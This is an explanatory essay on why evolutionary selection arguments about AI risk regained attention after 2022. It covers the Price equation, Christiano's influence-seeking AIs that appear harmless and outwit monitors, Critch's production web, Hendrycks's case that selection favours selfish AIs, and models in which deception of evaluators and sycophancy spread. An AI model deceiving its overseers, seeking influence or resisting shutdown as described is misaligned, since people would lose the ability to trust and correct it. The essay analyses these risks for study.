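# Why population-level selection arguments regained standing in AI risk thought after 2022

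## What selection arguments claim, and two explanations for their revival

Selection arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) hold that competition among many AI systems, and among the people and firms that use them, will spread whatever traits help a system multiply, whether or not those traits are good for humans. The reasoning comes from evolutionary biology, and Samuel Butler raised the worry in 1863 in "Darwin among the Machines". Modern versions date from the 1990s and early 2000s. For roughly two decades, most writers on AI risk gave them little weight because they expected a single AI to take control quickly. The arguments regained standing after 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by late 2026 researchers were building mathematical models of AI evolution and running experiments on it.

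The reason selection arguments regained standing affects how much anyone should believe them. If observations of real AI systems came to support the premises, a reader in 2026 has better grounds for the conclusion than a reader in 2004 had. If what changed was who worked on AI safety, who funded them and who was listening, the arguments may still be right, but they are no better supported than when most specialists passed over them. People may also exaggerate the revival, since the arguments may never have disappeared as completely as the usual account claims.

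### Selection among AI systems

A selection argument predicts the traits of future AIs from which variants multiply and persist, with little reference to any one designer's intentions. It requires a population of AIs but can work without assuming they have goals. The better-known argument about AI risk starts from a single agent's goals. It holds that a capable system, whatever its goals, has reason to keep itself running, gather resources and resist changes to those goals, because doing so helps with almost anything. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) credits this idea to Stephen Omohundro, who wrote of AI "drives", and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called it instrumental convergence.

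In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three principles that a population must satisfy to evolve by natural selection. Writers on AI, such as Hendrycks (2023) in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, now state them as variation (members of the population differ in their traits), retention (later versions resemble earlier ones) and differential fitness (variants spread at different rates).

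Lewontin left the mechanism of inheritance open, so passing on a habit by teaching would do as well as passing on genes. He also denied that competitors must fight over something scarce. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Selection does not require living things either. Lewontin described experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues obtained selection among bare RNA molecules in a test tube. In the presence of an inhibiting chemical, one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes, while the original took 4.1. In AI, copying a file of trained parameters is a very pure form of retention, and training a new model on an older one's answers is a looser form.

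The Price equation turns these conditions into arithmetic. George Price was a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, and his equation splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to change during copying. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in essentially this form:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i) + \mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)$$

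The index $i$ labels each member of the present population, the "parents". The trait's value in parent $i$ is $z_i$, its average over the population is $\bar{z}$, and the change in that average from one round of copying to the next is $\Delta\bar{z}$. The fitness $w_i$ is the number of copies parent $i$ leaves divided by the average number per parent, so fitness averages one. The difference $\Delta z_i$ is the trait's value in parent $i$'s copies minus its value in parent $i$. The symbol $\mathrm{E}$ means the average over all parents. The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}$, is the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages, and it is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more copies.

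The equation follows from these definitions alone. Each parent counts towards the next round in proportion to the copies it leaves, so the new average is $\mathrm{E}(w_i(z_i + \Delta z_i))$. Because $w_i$ averages one, subtracting the old average, $\mathrm{E}(z_i)$, leaves the two terms on the right.

Suppose that half of all AI assistants flatter their users. (Researchers call this sycophancy when it comes at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.) Suppose also that customers and developers copy the flattering assistants 1.2 times as often as the others, and that every copy behaves like its original. If there are 100 assistants and each of the 50 that don't flatter is copied once, those 50 leave 50 copies and the 50 flatterers leave 60. Flatterers then make up 60 of the 110 copies, or 54.5%.

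To get the same answer from the Price equation, let $z_i$ be 1 for a flatterer and 0 for a plain assistant, so $\bar{z}$ is the flatterers' share. An average assistant leaves 1.1 copies, so a flatterer's fitness is 1.2 divided by 1.1, or about 1.091. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.091 − 1 × 0.5, or about 0.045, and the second term is zero because the copies are perfect. Each further round multiplies the ratio of flatterers to plain assistants by 1.2. After ten rounds, the ratio is about 6.2 to 1 and the flatterers' share is about 86%.

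Nobody in the example intended for 86% of assistants to flatter users. The share that flatters grows by 4.5 percentage points in the first round but by only about 2 in the eleventh, because selection depends on variation and fewer plain assistants remain to be displaced.

Developers can counteract selection through the second term of the equation. If they retrain some of the copies so that one in twelve copies of a flatterer comes out plain, the loss exactly cancels the gain, and the share of flatterers stays at one half each round. If the retraining reaches one copy in six, flattery dies out. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, discusses a similar case from Robert Brandon. Richer members of a population have more offspring and wealth runs strongly in families, but average wealth stays the same because offspring tend to end up somewhat poorer than their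 parents. So the Lewontin conditions suffice for selection to operate, but they don't guarantee that the population changes. Whether a trait spreads among AI systems therefore depends as much on the strength of correction as on the strength of selection.

Gardner stresses that the Price equation is an identity, true of any population, and that a prediction needs a model of the mechanism. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, add that a covariance between a trait and fitness does not show that the trait causes the fitness, because a common cause may produce both. If the developer with the largest marketing budget also happens to make the most flattering assistant, flattery spreads as it does in the example, but a rival who copied the flattery would gain nothing.

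The conditions also don't determine whether the winning trait is dangerous, which depends on who or what does the selecting. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI for usefulness, which favours submissive and sycophantic systems with no drive to dominate. On this view, the danger is that flattery reinforces people's unrealistic beliefs. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models the question using population dynamics. AI lineages in the model depend partly on humans to restore them, and selection can sustain some behaviour that benefits humans as long as that dependence lasts and humans direct their help accurately enough towards the systems that behave well. Below a minimum accuracy, selection favours no such behaviour.

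An argument that selection creates AI *risk* therefore needs premises beyond the Lewontin conditions. There must be many AI systems rather than one, the traits that help them spread must be bad for people, and human correction must be too weak or too slow to cancel the effect. Evidence could support or undermine any of these premises.

### Early statements, and why the field set them aside

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) gave an early version of the argument for a different kind of digital mind, the "upload", which is a scanned human brain run as software. He imagined that engineers learn to make uploads before anyone can write a human-level AI from scratch. He thought natural selection changes ordinary human values too slowly to matter, because the world changes faster than people have children. Selection could act faster on uploads, because a copy has an adult's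 job skills as soon as it starts running, and only money and law limit copying.

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who agrees to be copied as long as each copy can earn enough for a life worth living. A few such lawyers are enough to drive the wage down to the lowest level any of them will accept, and most contract lawyers end up being copies of one person. Across the whole economy, the dominant values become those of the few original volunteers most willing to work hard for little pay. Investors speed this up by lending to those volunteers. Hanson expected total wealth to rise enough that nearly everyone could come out ahead, and he did not present the outcome as a disaster. This again shows that predicting what selection will produce is separate from judging whether the result is good.

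Hanson (1998) applied the same reasoning to interstellar colonists in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. Whatever the founders of a colonization wave wanted, its leading edge will eventually consist of colonists who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain, because the others will have fallen behind.

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two scenarios in which competition could eliminate much of what we value. In one, uploads hand over more and more of their mental functions to specialised modules, because those who keep doing their own arithmetic or making their own decisions lose out to those who don't. Eventually, an advanced and wealthy society contains nobody who is conscious. In the other, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except work. Bostrom used these scenarios to challenge the assumption that evolution tends towards things we value, and did not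 claim that either would happen.

His discussion of remedies had more influence on what followed. He argued that preventing the harmful variants from arising will not work, since some people alive today would already copy themselves and give up leisure for an advantage. Society would have to change which traits bring an advantage, for instance by taxing the outsourcing of mental functions. But a country that did this alone would fall behind rivals that did not, and selection would return at the level of countries. Only a "singleton" could keep such a policy in place. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It might be a world government, a dictatorship, or a machine that nothing else can threaten. A singleton has no outside competitors, so there is no higher level at which selection could work against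 its policies.

Much of the AI risk field came to expect a singleton anyway, in the form of an AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, had as his default scenario a system that improves itself so fast that it gains "nearly absolute physical power over our world" (quoted by Burden and colleagues). Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton of some kind would eventually form. In a fast takeoff, where AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in days to months, there is no time for many variants to compete, and with one AI there is no population to select from. The outcome then depends on the goals its builders gave it, which is the subject of instrumental convergence. Bostrom had already separated these dangers in his 2004 paper, where he listed self-improving AI with badly chosen goals among the sudden catastrophes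 and set those aside to write about evolution.

The exclusion was never complete. On the Extropians, a futurist mailing list, Hanson remarked that a single power in control of Earth might still have to compete with powers elsewhere in the universe. The more practical gap was the assumption of a quick and total victory, which was long disputed in the debate over the speed of takeoff. Without that victory, the result is a multipolar scenario. *Multipolar Scenarios*, an AI Alignment Forum entry by Raemon and Dakara, describes this as a future where no single AI or agent takes over, and traces the idea to Bostrom's own book *Superintelligence*. Such a future again contains a population of agents, so the selection argument applies.

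### Evidence or attention

The core of the argument was in print by 2004, along with a proposed remedy, so the revival after 2022 did not happen because the idea was new. The argument came from a small circle (Hanson thanked Bostrom for comments in 1998, and Bostrom thanked Hanson in 2004). It rested on no observations of AI systems, because no system yet deserved the name.

According to the evidence explanation, selection arguments revived because new facts supported their premises. Several developers released rival systems, users and firms chose among them, and people could watch which traits spread. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* opens by saying that Butler's old conjecture has gained relevance because AI systems "increasingly exhibit the conditions of evolution by natural selection". According to the attention explanation, the people, institutions, money or audience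 of AI safety changed, and an old argument found new readers. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) remarks that arguments about AI evolution are still "largely made in the abstract", which fits the attention explanation better. In 1970, Lewontin made a similar complaint about selection on units other than the individual organism, for which he found a great deal of theory and almost no direct verification.

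Both explanations can be partly true, and four questions help to judge how much each one explains. The first is whether the supposed cause came before the revival. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* describes an experiment designed to meet the Lewontin conditions, in which AI agents developed undesirable traits that nobody had directly rewarded. This result supports the selection argument, but it dates from October 2026, so it cannot explain why anyone took the argument up in 2023.

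People persuaded by an event usually mention it, so one test of each explanation is whether the literature cites the event in question. A citation is weaker evidence than it seems, because writers also attach recent news to views they already held. But if a whole literature never mentions a supposedly decisive event, the event probably wasn't decisive.

Some possible causes of the revival bear on a premise of the selection argument, and others do not. A large grant to AI safety researchers may produce many papers on selection without making it any more likely that flattering assistants multiply faster than plain ones. A record of users leaving plain assistants for flattering ones would make that more likely, even if no researcher noticed it.

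The hardest question is whether the argument would have revived without a particular event, because nobody can rerun the years after 2022 with that event removed. The best substitute is to look for people who made the argument before the event and see whether anyone listened. ChatGPT's success drew competitors into the market, which bears on the premise that there will be many AI systems, but it also brought AI risk a far larger audience, so a revival that followed it fits either explanation.

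## The scenarios and survey of 2019 to 2021

Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, AI safety researchers had spent several years describing catastrophes in which no single AI takes over the world, and had estimated in a survey how likely such catastrophes were. ChatGPT cannot have caused this earlier work, so the work helps date the revival.

Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) was an early account of the change. It compared newer arguments with the one in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which centres on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to try to do what people want. Bostrom's case for a single dominant AI also relies on a sudden jump in capability. Adamczewski wrote that by 2019, arguments without some of these features had become prominent. Some still concerned misaligned AI but did not assume a sudden jump. Others concerned deliberate misuse, war between great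 powers, or the erosion of human values by competition, a danger Hanson and Bostrom had described years before. Adamczewski added that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than Bostrom's.

### Christiano on measurement and influence-seeking

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, described AI failure in two parts. He thought it would probably look different from the stock picture he opened with, in which a powerful, malicious AI surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else.

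Part 1 argues that trial and error works well for any goal that people can easily measure over a short time. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. The same method can't help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether he decided well. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so society keeps getting better at hitting measurable targets that stand in for what people want. For example, police forces reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and companies raise profits by manipulating customers.

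People fix the targets until the fixing becomes too complicated for human reasoning, and then they hand that over to trial and error as well. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily, much as Bostrom had warned in 2004. Meanwhile people really are getting richer, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

Part 2 adds AIs that seek influence. Training a modern AI system means searching through a huge number of policies (rules for choosing actions) and refining the ones that score well. Once the policies understand the world well enough, some may seek influence, and these will score well too, because performing well in training is a good way to obtain influence later. Christiano said he didn't know how often this would happen. Influence-seekers could be common, because many different goals give an AI a reason to seek influence,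 while the goal its developers intended is very specific. But training changes successful policies gradually, and a policy might be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

After deployment, the influence-seekers make themselves useful and look harmless. People try to favour systems that seem well behaved, so seeming well behaved becomes the best way to gain influence. Automated monitoring works only while the monitors can outthink the systems they watch, and the monitors may be influence-seekers themselves. Eventually society depends so heavily on these systems that it couldn't recover if many failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off a few failures, which cause others.

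This argument relies only partly on selection. Christiano claims that an influence-seeking policy scores as well in training as an honest one. If so, the covariance between influence-seeking and fitness in the Price equation is roughly zero, and training neither removes influence-seekers nor favours them. How many there are to begin with depends on how many goals lead to influence-seeking, which is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence. Selection matters mainly at the next step, where patterns that try to expand their influence end up with more of it than patterns that don't. Christiano's examples include organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. He expected such patterns to dominate any large, complex system unless competition or deliberate suppression stopped them.

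He thought the same basic problems would arise inside one laboratory if takeoff were fast enough, so he did not tie the argument to a world full of rival AIs. He also wrote that none of his concerns were novel.

### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, centred his scenarios on companies. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he described several ways AI could lead to human extinction without any single person, company or machine being the cause. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Talking the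 whole group out of going can even be easier than talking one member out of it.

His main story, the "production web", starts when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build management software, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Companies that are slow to adopt it fall behind, which puts pressure on the others to automate.

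The most automated companies make deals faster, and they start trading mainly with one another. Together they cover materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, so they need nothing from other companies. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, machines have replaced almost all of the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

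Human-run banks are now too slow, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Lawyers struggle to show that anyone has suffered harm, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, no one can stop the companies, because their facilities are too well defended and too important to people's basic needs. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

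Critch then retold the story with the roles changed but the same ending. In these versions, engineers lose their jobs before managers, or banks automate instead of being left behind, and countries with strict regulations loosen them or lose importance. Critch concluded that aligning or shutting down one company's AI would not be enough. He wanted both AI systems with strong preferences against human extinction and less competitive pressure to produce.

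This story closely fits the Lewontin conditions. Companies differ in how far they automate, they keep software that works, and the more automated ones outgrow the others. But Critch mostly wrote of "competitive pressure", which he compared to a control loop that keeps the world moving towards faster production. His most Darwinian version of the story takes about two years. In it, automated organisations cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and gives rise to five more a day. Critch thought this was more likely with many competing powers than with one, because competition selects for agents that produce things more quickly.

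### Whether aligned companies would lose

Christiano objected in the comments that the story never explains why the shareholders lose out. A company whose AI is aligned with its owners would also automate everything, join the web and produce as efficiently as it could. It would then use the proceeds for its shareholders' benefit. He argued that competition may force companies to produce and invest, but it doesn't determine what anyone eventually does with the returns.

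Christiano also thought that selection against human values would be very slow. Suppose that participants in the economy reinvest 99% of their income on average, but one reinvests only 95% and spends the rest on human welfare. Christiano estimated that the bigger spender's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. The loss is even smaller in the simplest model, where growth rates are proportional to the fraction reinvested. The bigger spender's wealth then grows by a factor of 10,000 to the power of 0.95/0.99, or about 6,900, and its share falls by less than a third. Christiano added that taxes typically move more than that from high savers to low savers. In the terms of the Price equation, correction would easily outweigh selection.

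Critch agreed that supporting humans takes few resources in the long run. He was worried about an earlier stage, and he treated alignment as a matter of degree. In his scenario, an automated chief executive at first checks in regularly with its board. The board finds that the meetings are making the company uncompetitive, so it tells the AI to act without them, even though the AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. People lose control even though each AI has followed its instructions.

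Christiano replied that an AI which keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board wants is a standard case of misalignment. On that view, the production web is the familiar alignment problem involving more companies. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, argued that aligned AI advisers would warn governments of the danger. A handful of major powers could then force a slowdown, he argued, because so small a group could bargain with each other and would be strong enough to withstand the losses.

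Christiano also used a selection argument against the story. Critch had suggested that the production-maximising parts of rival societies would cooperate better than the societies themselves could. Christiano asked why American widget makers would share their know-how with Chinese ones, when selection would favour firms that charged for it. Critch answered that even two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained.

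Much of this dispute depends on how much growth a company gives up by keeping humans in charge. If it gives up four percentage points of income, Christiano's figure, it loses ground slowly. But if human oversight halved its growth rate, the company would grow 100-fold while its rivals grew 10,000-fold, and its size relative to theirs would fall by 99%. Neither side had measured this loss. The exchange shows how far Critch had moved from the singleton story. He gave at least a 10% chance that a multi-party race to the bottom would drive humanity extinct this century, and at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world.

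### The survey of August 2020

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) gives a broader view of the field than one researcher's odds can. The survey went to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. Respondents supposed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent, and estimated how likely it was that each of several scenarios had been responsible.

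One of the scenarios, labelled "Superintelligence", was a single hostile AI that quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. The two parts of Christiano's essay appeared as separate options. The remaining options were deliberate misuse of AI, a war made possible by AI, and "other scenarios". Critch's production web wasn't an option, because he published it seven months later.

No scenario stood out. The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". In the full results, the average probability was 16% for both the single superintelligence and Christiano's influence-seekers. But respondents disagreed widely, and for every scenario at least one of them gave a probability of 70% or more. They were also unsure of their own answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (picking answers at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds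 on a fair die).

In the survey, 69% of respondents also said they had lowered their probability for the single-superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and his co-authors cautioned that these respondents may have come to think other catastrophes were more likely to happen first, rather than come to doubt a fast takeoff.

To see why the caveat matters, suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that a single AI will take over, and knows of no other way for AI to cause a catastrophe. If a catastrophe happens, she is certain that a single AI caused it. Later she reads about other scenarios and gives them a combined chance of 5%. If a catastrophe happens, she now thinks there is a 50% chance that a single AI caused it, though she considers a takeover as likely as before. If respondents answered the question about past views in this conditional way, a figure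 of 69% could arise without anyone coming to think a singleton takeover less likely. The question also relied on respondents remembering their past views, sometimes from years earlier.

Even on this reading, the single superintelligence had become one scenario among several. Clarke and colleagues remark that almost all of the others had become salient only in the previous four years or so, which places the change roughly between 2016 and 2020. In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Alexander (2021) concluded from the survey that some people still worried about superintelligence, but that concerns had "diversified a lot over the past few years".

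### What had returned before ChatGPT

The singleton story had therefore lost much of its influence at least two years before ChatGPT. Events from 2023 onwards may explain why selection arguments became prominent, but not why researchers had returned to scenarios with many competing AIs. Critch's list of predecessors goes back further. It includes a 2014 essay by Alexander on systems that persist even though everyone in them hates them, Alexander's 2016 idea of an "ascended economy" of companies that run without humans, and work from the same year on AI companies racing to the bottom on safety.

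Doubts about a fast takeoff are one possible cause of this earlier return. Burden and colleagues also credit the success of deep learning after 2012, which gave researchers a better idea of what advanced AI might look like. Part 2 of Christiano's essay draws on this evidence when it treats training as a search through policies that nobody designed individually. But the evidence is about how developers build AI systems, and it doesn't show which systems spread once they are in use. A commenter on Adamczewski's essay proposed an explanation closer to the attention explanation. The commenter pointed out that people who worried mainly about misuse must have existed in 2010, and suggested that perhaps the AI safety community had only since begun to count them as members.

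The return also involved very little evolutionary theory. Christiano mentioned natural ecosystems in passing, and Alexander put "evolve" and "select" in quotation marks when summarising Christiano. An exception is *Intelligence or Evolution?*, a short post written for an impromptu blogging day in October 2021. It asks whether the future will be shaped by what someone wanted or by what selective forces favoured. The post counts Critch's processes as evolution and leaves the question open.

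One commenter replied that superintelligent AIs would end Darwinian evolution because they would want their descendants to keep their goals and could prevent copying mistakes with error-correcting codes, using perhaps 0.001% of their resources. But perfect copying doesn't stop selection among variants that already exist, as with the flattering assistants. The commenter's stronger point was that the first powerful AIs would prevent anyone from creating rivals, which brings back much of the singleton story.

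Evolutionary language remained uncommon long afterwards. AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, last updated in 2024, lists destructive competition driven by "selection pressure" separately, but describes malign AI agents taking control as apparently the most discussed extinction scenario. As late as May 2026, Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* complained that the debate about catastrophic risk paid surprisingly little attention to natural selection, and that most commentators still invoked instrumental convergence.

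## Hendrycks's 2023 argument and the domestication objection

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, Dan Hendrycks published *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, which supplied the evolutionary theory that Christiano and Critch had mostly left out. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and usually writes for machine-learning researchers, but he wrote this paper for a wide audience.

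Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition will weaken the safety measures that would otherwise determine which systems survive. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises are true, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, even if some developers build AIs that are not.

### How AIs meet the Lewontin conditions

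Selection requires variation, meaning many AIs that differ from one another. Hendrycks tells a story, which he considers far too optimistic, about a laboratory called OpenMind that discovers a simple recipe for human-level AI. OpenMind sells it so cheaply that rivals have little reason to develop their own, and the AIs everyone uses reflect the intentions of one group of trustworthy researchers. In such a world, there is almost no variation for selection to act on.

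Hendrycks also rejects the darker single-AI story, in which one system escapes a laboratory and controls the world after an almost overnight takeoff. He finds it more reasonable to expect AIs to spread gradually and improve at one task after another. Most of his reasons concern why people would want many AIs. Several AIs can work in parallel, and armies, companies and individuals need different things. Combining several systems' predictions is usually more accurate than using one alone, and a varied population is less likely to share a single fatal weakness.

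These are good reasons to expect many AIs if there is time for them to spread, but there may not be, because an AI that improved itself drastically within days could take control before anyone built the others. Hendrycks gives no estimate of how long takeoff will last. His variation premise is therefore a forecast about the speed of takeoff, and if the forecast is wrong, the rest of the argument doesn't apply.

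Retention is easier to establish. Developers copy models, modify old versions and train new systems to imitate existing ones. Even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked before. Hendrycks argues that retention is compatible with rapid progress, because a dramatic change over a year can consist of many small steps between similar versions.

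For differential fitness, Hendrycks lists traits that could make people adopt an AI or keep it, such as being useful, merely seeming useful, or being hard to switch off. People are more likely to deactivate an AI that is easy to switch off than one embedded in a company's daily operations, so the second persists even though nobody chose it for being hard to remove. Weak scruples may also help, because an AI instructed not to get caught breaking the law has every option open to one that never breaks the law, plus others.

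Hendrycks concludes that some selection among AIs is certain and that only its intensity is in doubt. But his own appendix applies the same three conditions to musical genres, car designs and legal systems, so meeting them isn't very alarming in itself. He replies that car designs are not agents and that political parties cannot exist without people, whereas AIs may eventually be able to. He expects intense selection if AIs adapt quickly, vary widely and face strong economic or international competition.

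### What "selfish" means, and why altruism might fail

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an individual's own information, such as its genes or its program, at the expense of others, whether or not the individual intends this. For example, a parasite called the lancet liver fluke, which bears the ant no malice, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it and become the fluke's next host. By the same definition, an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless has behaved selfishly, even if it does not know what a human is. An AI that helps similar AIs but not people also counts as selfish, because the AIs it helps carry much of the same information.

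This definition of selfishness makes the conclusion easier to reach but less frightening. By this standard, spreadsheet software that displaced bookkeepers was selfish. The catastrophe Hendrycks describes requires AIs that deceive people, accumulate power and resist being shut down, and he acknowledges in the appendix that selfishness in his sense doesn't entail power-seeking or self-preservation. An agent may spread its information better by giving resources to its offspring or sacrificing itself for its relatives. The argument therefore needs a further step, from AIs that spread at our expense to AIs that fight us for control. Hendrycks supports that step with plausible examples, such as an AI that is hard to switch off, rather than a general proof.

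Altruism is also common in nature. Vampire bats, for example, regurgitate blood for group members that failed to feed that night. Hendrycks reviews the usual explanations of such behaviour and argues that the mechanisms they describe would not protect people from AIs.

Reciprocity, where one animal helps another and later gets help in return, works only while both have something to offer. Hendrycks thinks people will have little to offer AIs that are far more capable than they are, much as people rarely cooperate with ravens. Kin selection favours helping a relative when the relative's benefit, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss. Hendrycks states this inequality the wrong way round, but the error doesn't affect his point. AIs are much more closely related to one another than to people, so kin selection would make them favour other AIs. Group selection favours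 groups whose members cooperate, but it gives a group of AIs no reason to include people who slow it down. It can also make groups vicious towards outsiders, as with chimpanzee troops.

Hendrycks argues against relying on more intelligent AIs to reason their way to better morals. For that to work, there must be moral truths that reason can discover, those truths must be good for humans, and AIs must act on them. He thinks it would be folly to bet humanity's future on all three. He puts more hope in well-designed training incentives, in an "artificial conscience" that screens out immoral actions, and in coalitions of AIs and people that restrain any AI trying to dominate the rest.

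The case against reciprocity matters most here, and it depends on how long AIs will need people. AIs still need people to pay for their electricity, build their chips and restart them when they fail, and as long as they do, people have a great deal to offer.

### What evidence the paper used, and where the argument went next

None of the paper's 87 references is dated after 2022. Many concern biology, anthropology or philosophy. The AI examples include AlphaZero, a 2018 program that taught itself chess and Go, and Cicero, a 2022 system from Meta that plays the negotiation game *Diplomacy* and sometimes betrays its allies. Hendrycks mentions that users got ChatGPT to explain how to build a bomb within days of its release, but he cites the 2020 paper on its predecessor, GPT-3. He consulted two of the cited web pages on 12 and 13 December 2022, so he was already working on the paper about two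 weeks after ChatGPT appeared. After the paper's first release, he added a more recent remark by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton to the text.

The closest he comes to direct evidence of harmful selection is a short history of AI methods. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. AlphaZero was far more versatile, but nobody could read its reasons for a move. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not planned. At each stage, a more capable method displaced one that people understood better, so an unwanted property, opacity, spread alongside a wanted one, capability. But the history doesn't show that AIs became more deceptive or more inclined to seek power, and it includes no data on which AI systems people copied.

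New evidence from after 2022 therefore can't explain why Hendrycks made the argument. But the audience had changed. On 31 May 2023, *Time* published a short version, *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (Hendrycks, 2023). It begins with a recent statement by AI experts warning of "the risk of extinction from AI". Then it describes a chief executive who lets an AI assistant draft emails, later gives it the whole inbox and access to bank accounts, and ends up with a largely nominal job because companies that automate less fall behind. The story closely resembles Critch's production web. Hendrycks adds an example that readers could recognise from their own phones. Social media companies keep the recommendation algorithms that hold people's attention and discard the others, so the most addictive ones survive.

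In June 2023, Hendrycks and two colleagues included a condensed version of the argument in a long overview of catastrophic AI risks. It appears in the chapter on AI races, after discussions of military and corporate competition, and selection had by then become a general description of what racing does to technology. The overview also used events from 2023 that the original paper lacked, such as Microsoft's hurried launch of an AI search engine in February and the threats its chatbot made to users within weeks. These events are evidence that companies were rushing, which bears on how hard they compete, but they don't show that threatening chatbots spread faster than polite ones.

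### Cowen's request for a model

In April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen criticized Hendrycks's paper for having no formal model, in a Marginal Revolution post titled *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* Evolutionary biology and economics have many such models, and Cowen thought that someone who put the probability of doom above 80%, as he said Hendrycks did, should have built one. He was also unimpressed by the paper's anecdotes. One was about a Paris dog that pushed children into the Seine because people gave it a steak for each rescue. Another was about a bounty on cobras in colonial Delhi that led people to breed them, a story Cowen thought was probably false.

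Cowen wanted any model to include two assumptions. The first was that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days, and few people try to hire ruthless assistants. The second was that people can give AIs incentives, as an employer does by tying pay to results when she can't watch her staff all day. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. In theory, a worker who doesn't mind risk can take on all the gains and losses from the job, so he has every reason to do it well. A worker who dislikes risk will slack off to some degree. Cowen argued that people would stop investing in AIs if they slacked off completely.

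The assumption about pleasing people offers limited reassurance, because flattery also pleases people. Hendrycks had already suggested that training on human approval could produce AIs that tell users what they want to hear. But Cowen was right that the outcome depends on how people choose, and the paper had not explained how.

Formal models that cite Hendrycks appeared three years later. Harris's *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) assumes that AIs design their successors while people decide how much computing power each design receives. An AI's fitness is the computing power its descendants get. Harris found that fitness need not rise, since AIs could keep designing worse successors. Fitness does approach its highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of faithful copies.

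If people allocate computing power according to their own impressions, an AI gains from real ability and, separately, from deceiving its evaluators. Harris shows that selection then favours both ability and deception. In this model people keep the AIs they judge best, as Cowen's first assumption requires, but deception still spreads. Harris suggests that allocating computing power by objective test results instead of human judgement could reduce the problem.

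*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, which Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao released in November 2026, comes closer to Cowen's second assumption. In its model, an AI either uses a fraction $c$ of its resources to provide a service to people or uses all of them to copy itself. People reward some AIs with extra resources worth a fraction $B$ of an AI's normal output. They reward a helpful AI with probability $s$ and an unhelpful one with probability $1-s$, so $s$ measures how well they tell the two apart.

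In ordinary times, a helpful AI ends up with $1-c+sB$ on average, and an unhelpful one with $1+(1-s)B$. Helping pays for itself if

$$(2s-1)B \ge c.$$

If helping uses 10% of an AI's resources and people judge correctly 75% of the time, the reward must be worth at least 20% of normal output. If they judge correctly only 60% of the time, it must be worth at least 50%. If they judge correctly half the time or less, no reward is large enough.

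Even without rewards, helping can benefit an AI as a kind of insurance, because people may choose to restore helpful AIs after a failure that hits a whole family of models at once. But the share of helpful actions this sustains can't exceed the probability of such a failure divided by the disadvantage of helping. If failures strike in 2% of training and deployment cycles and helping carries a 10% disadvantage, at most 20% of actions will be helpful, even if people never misjudge an AI.

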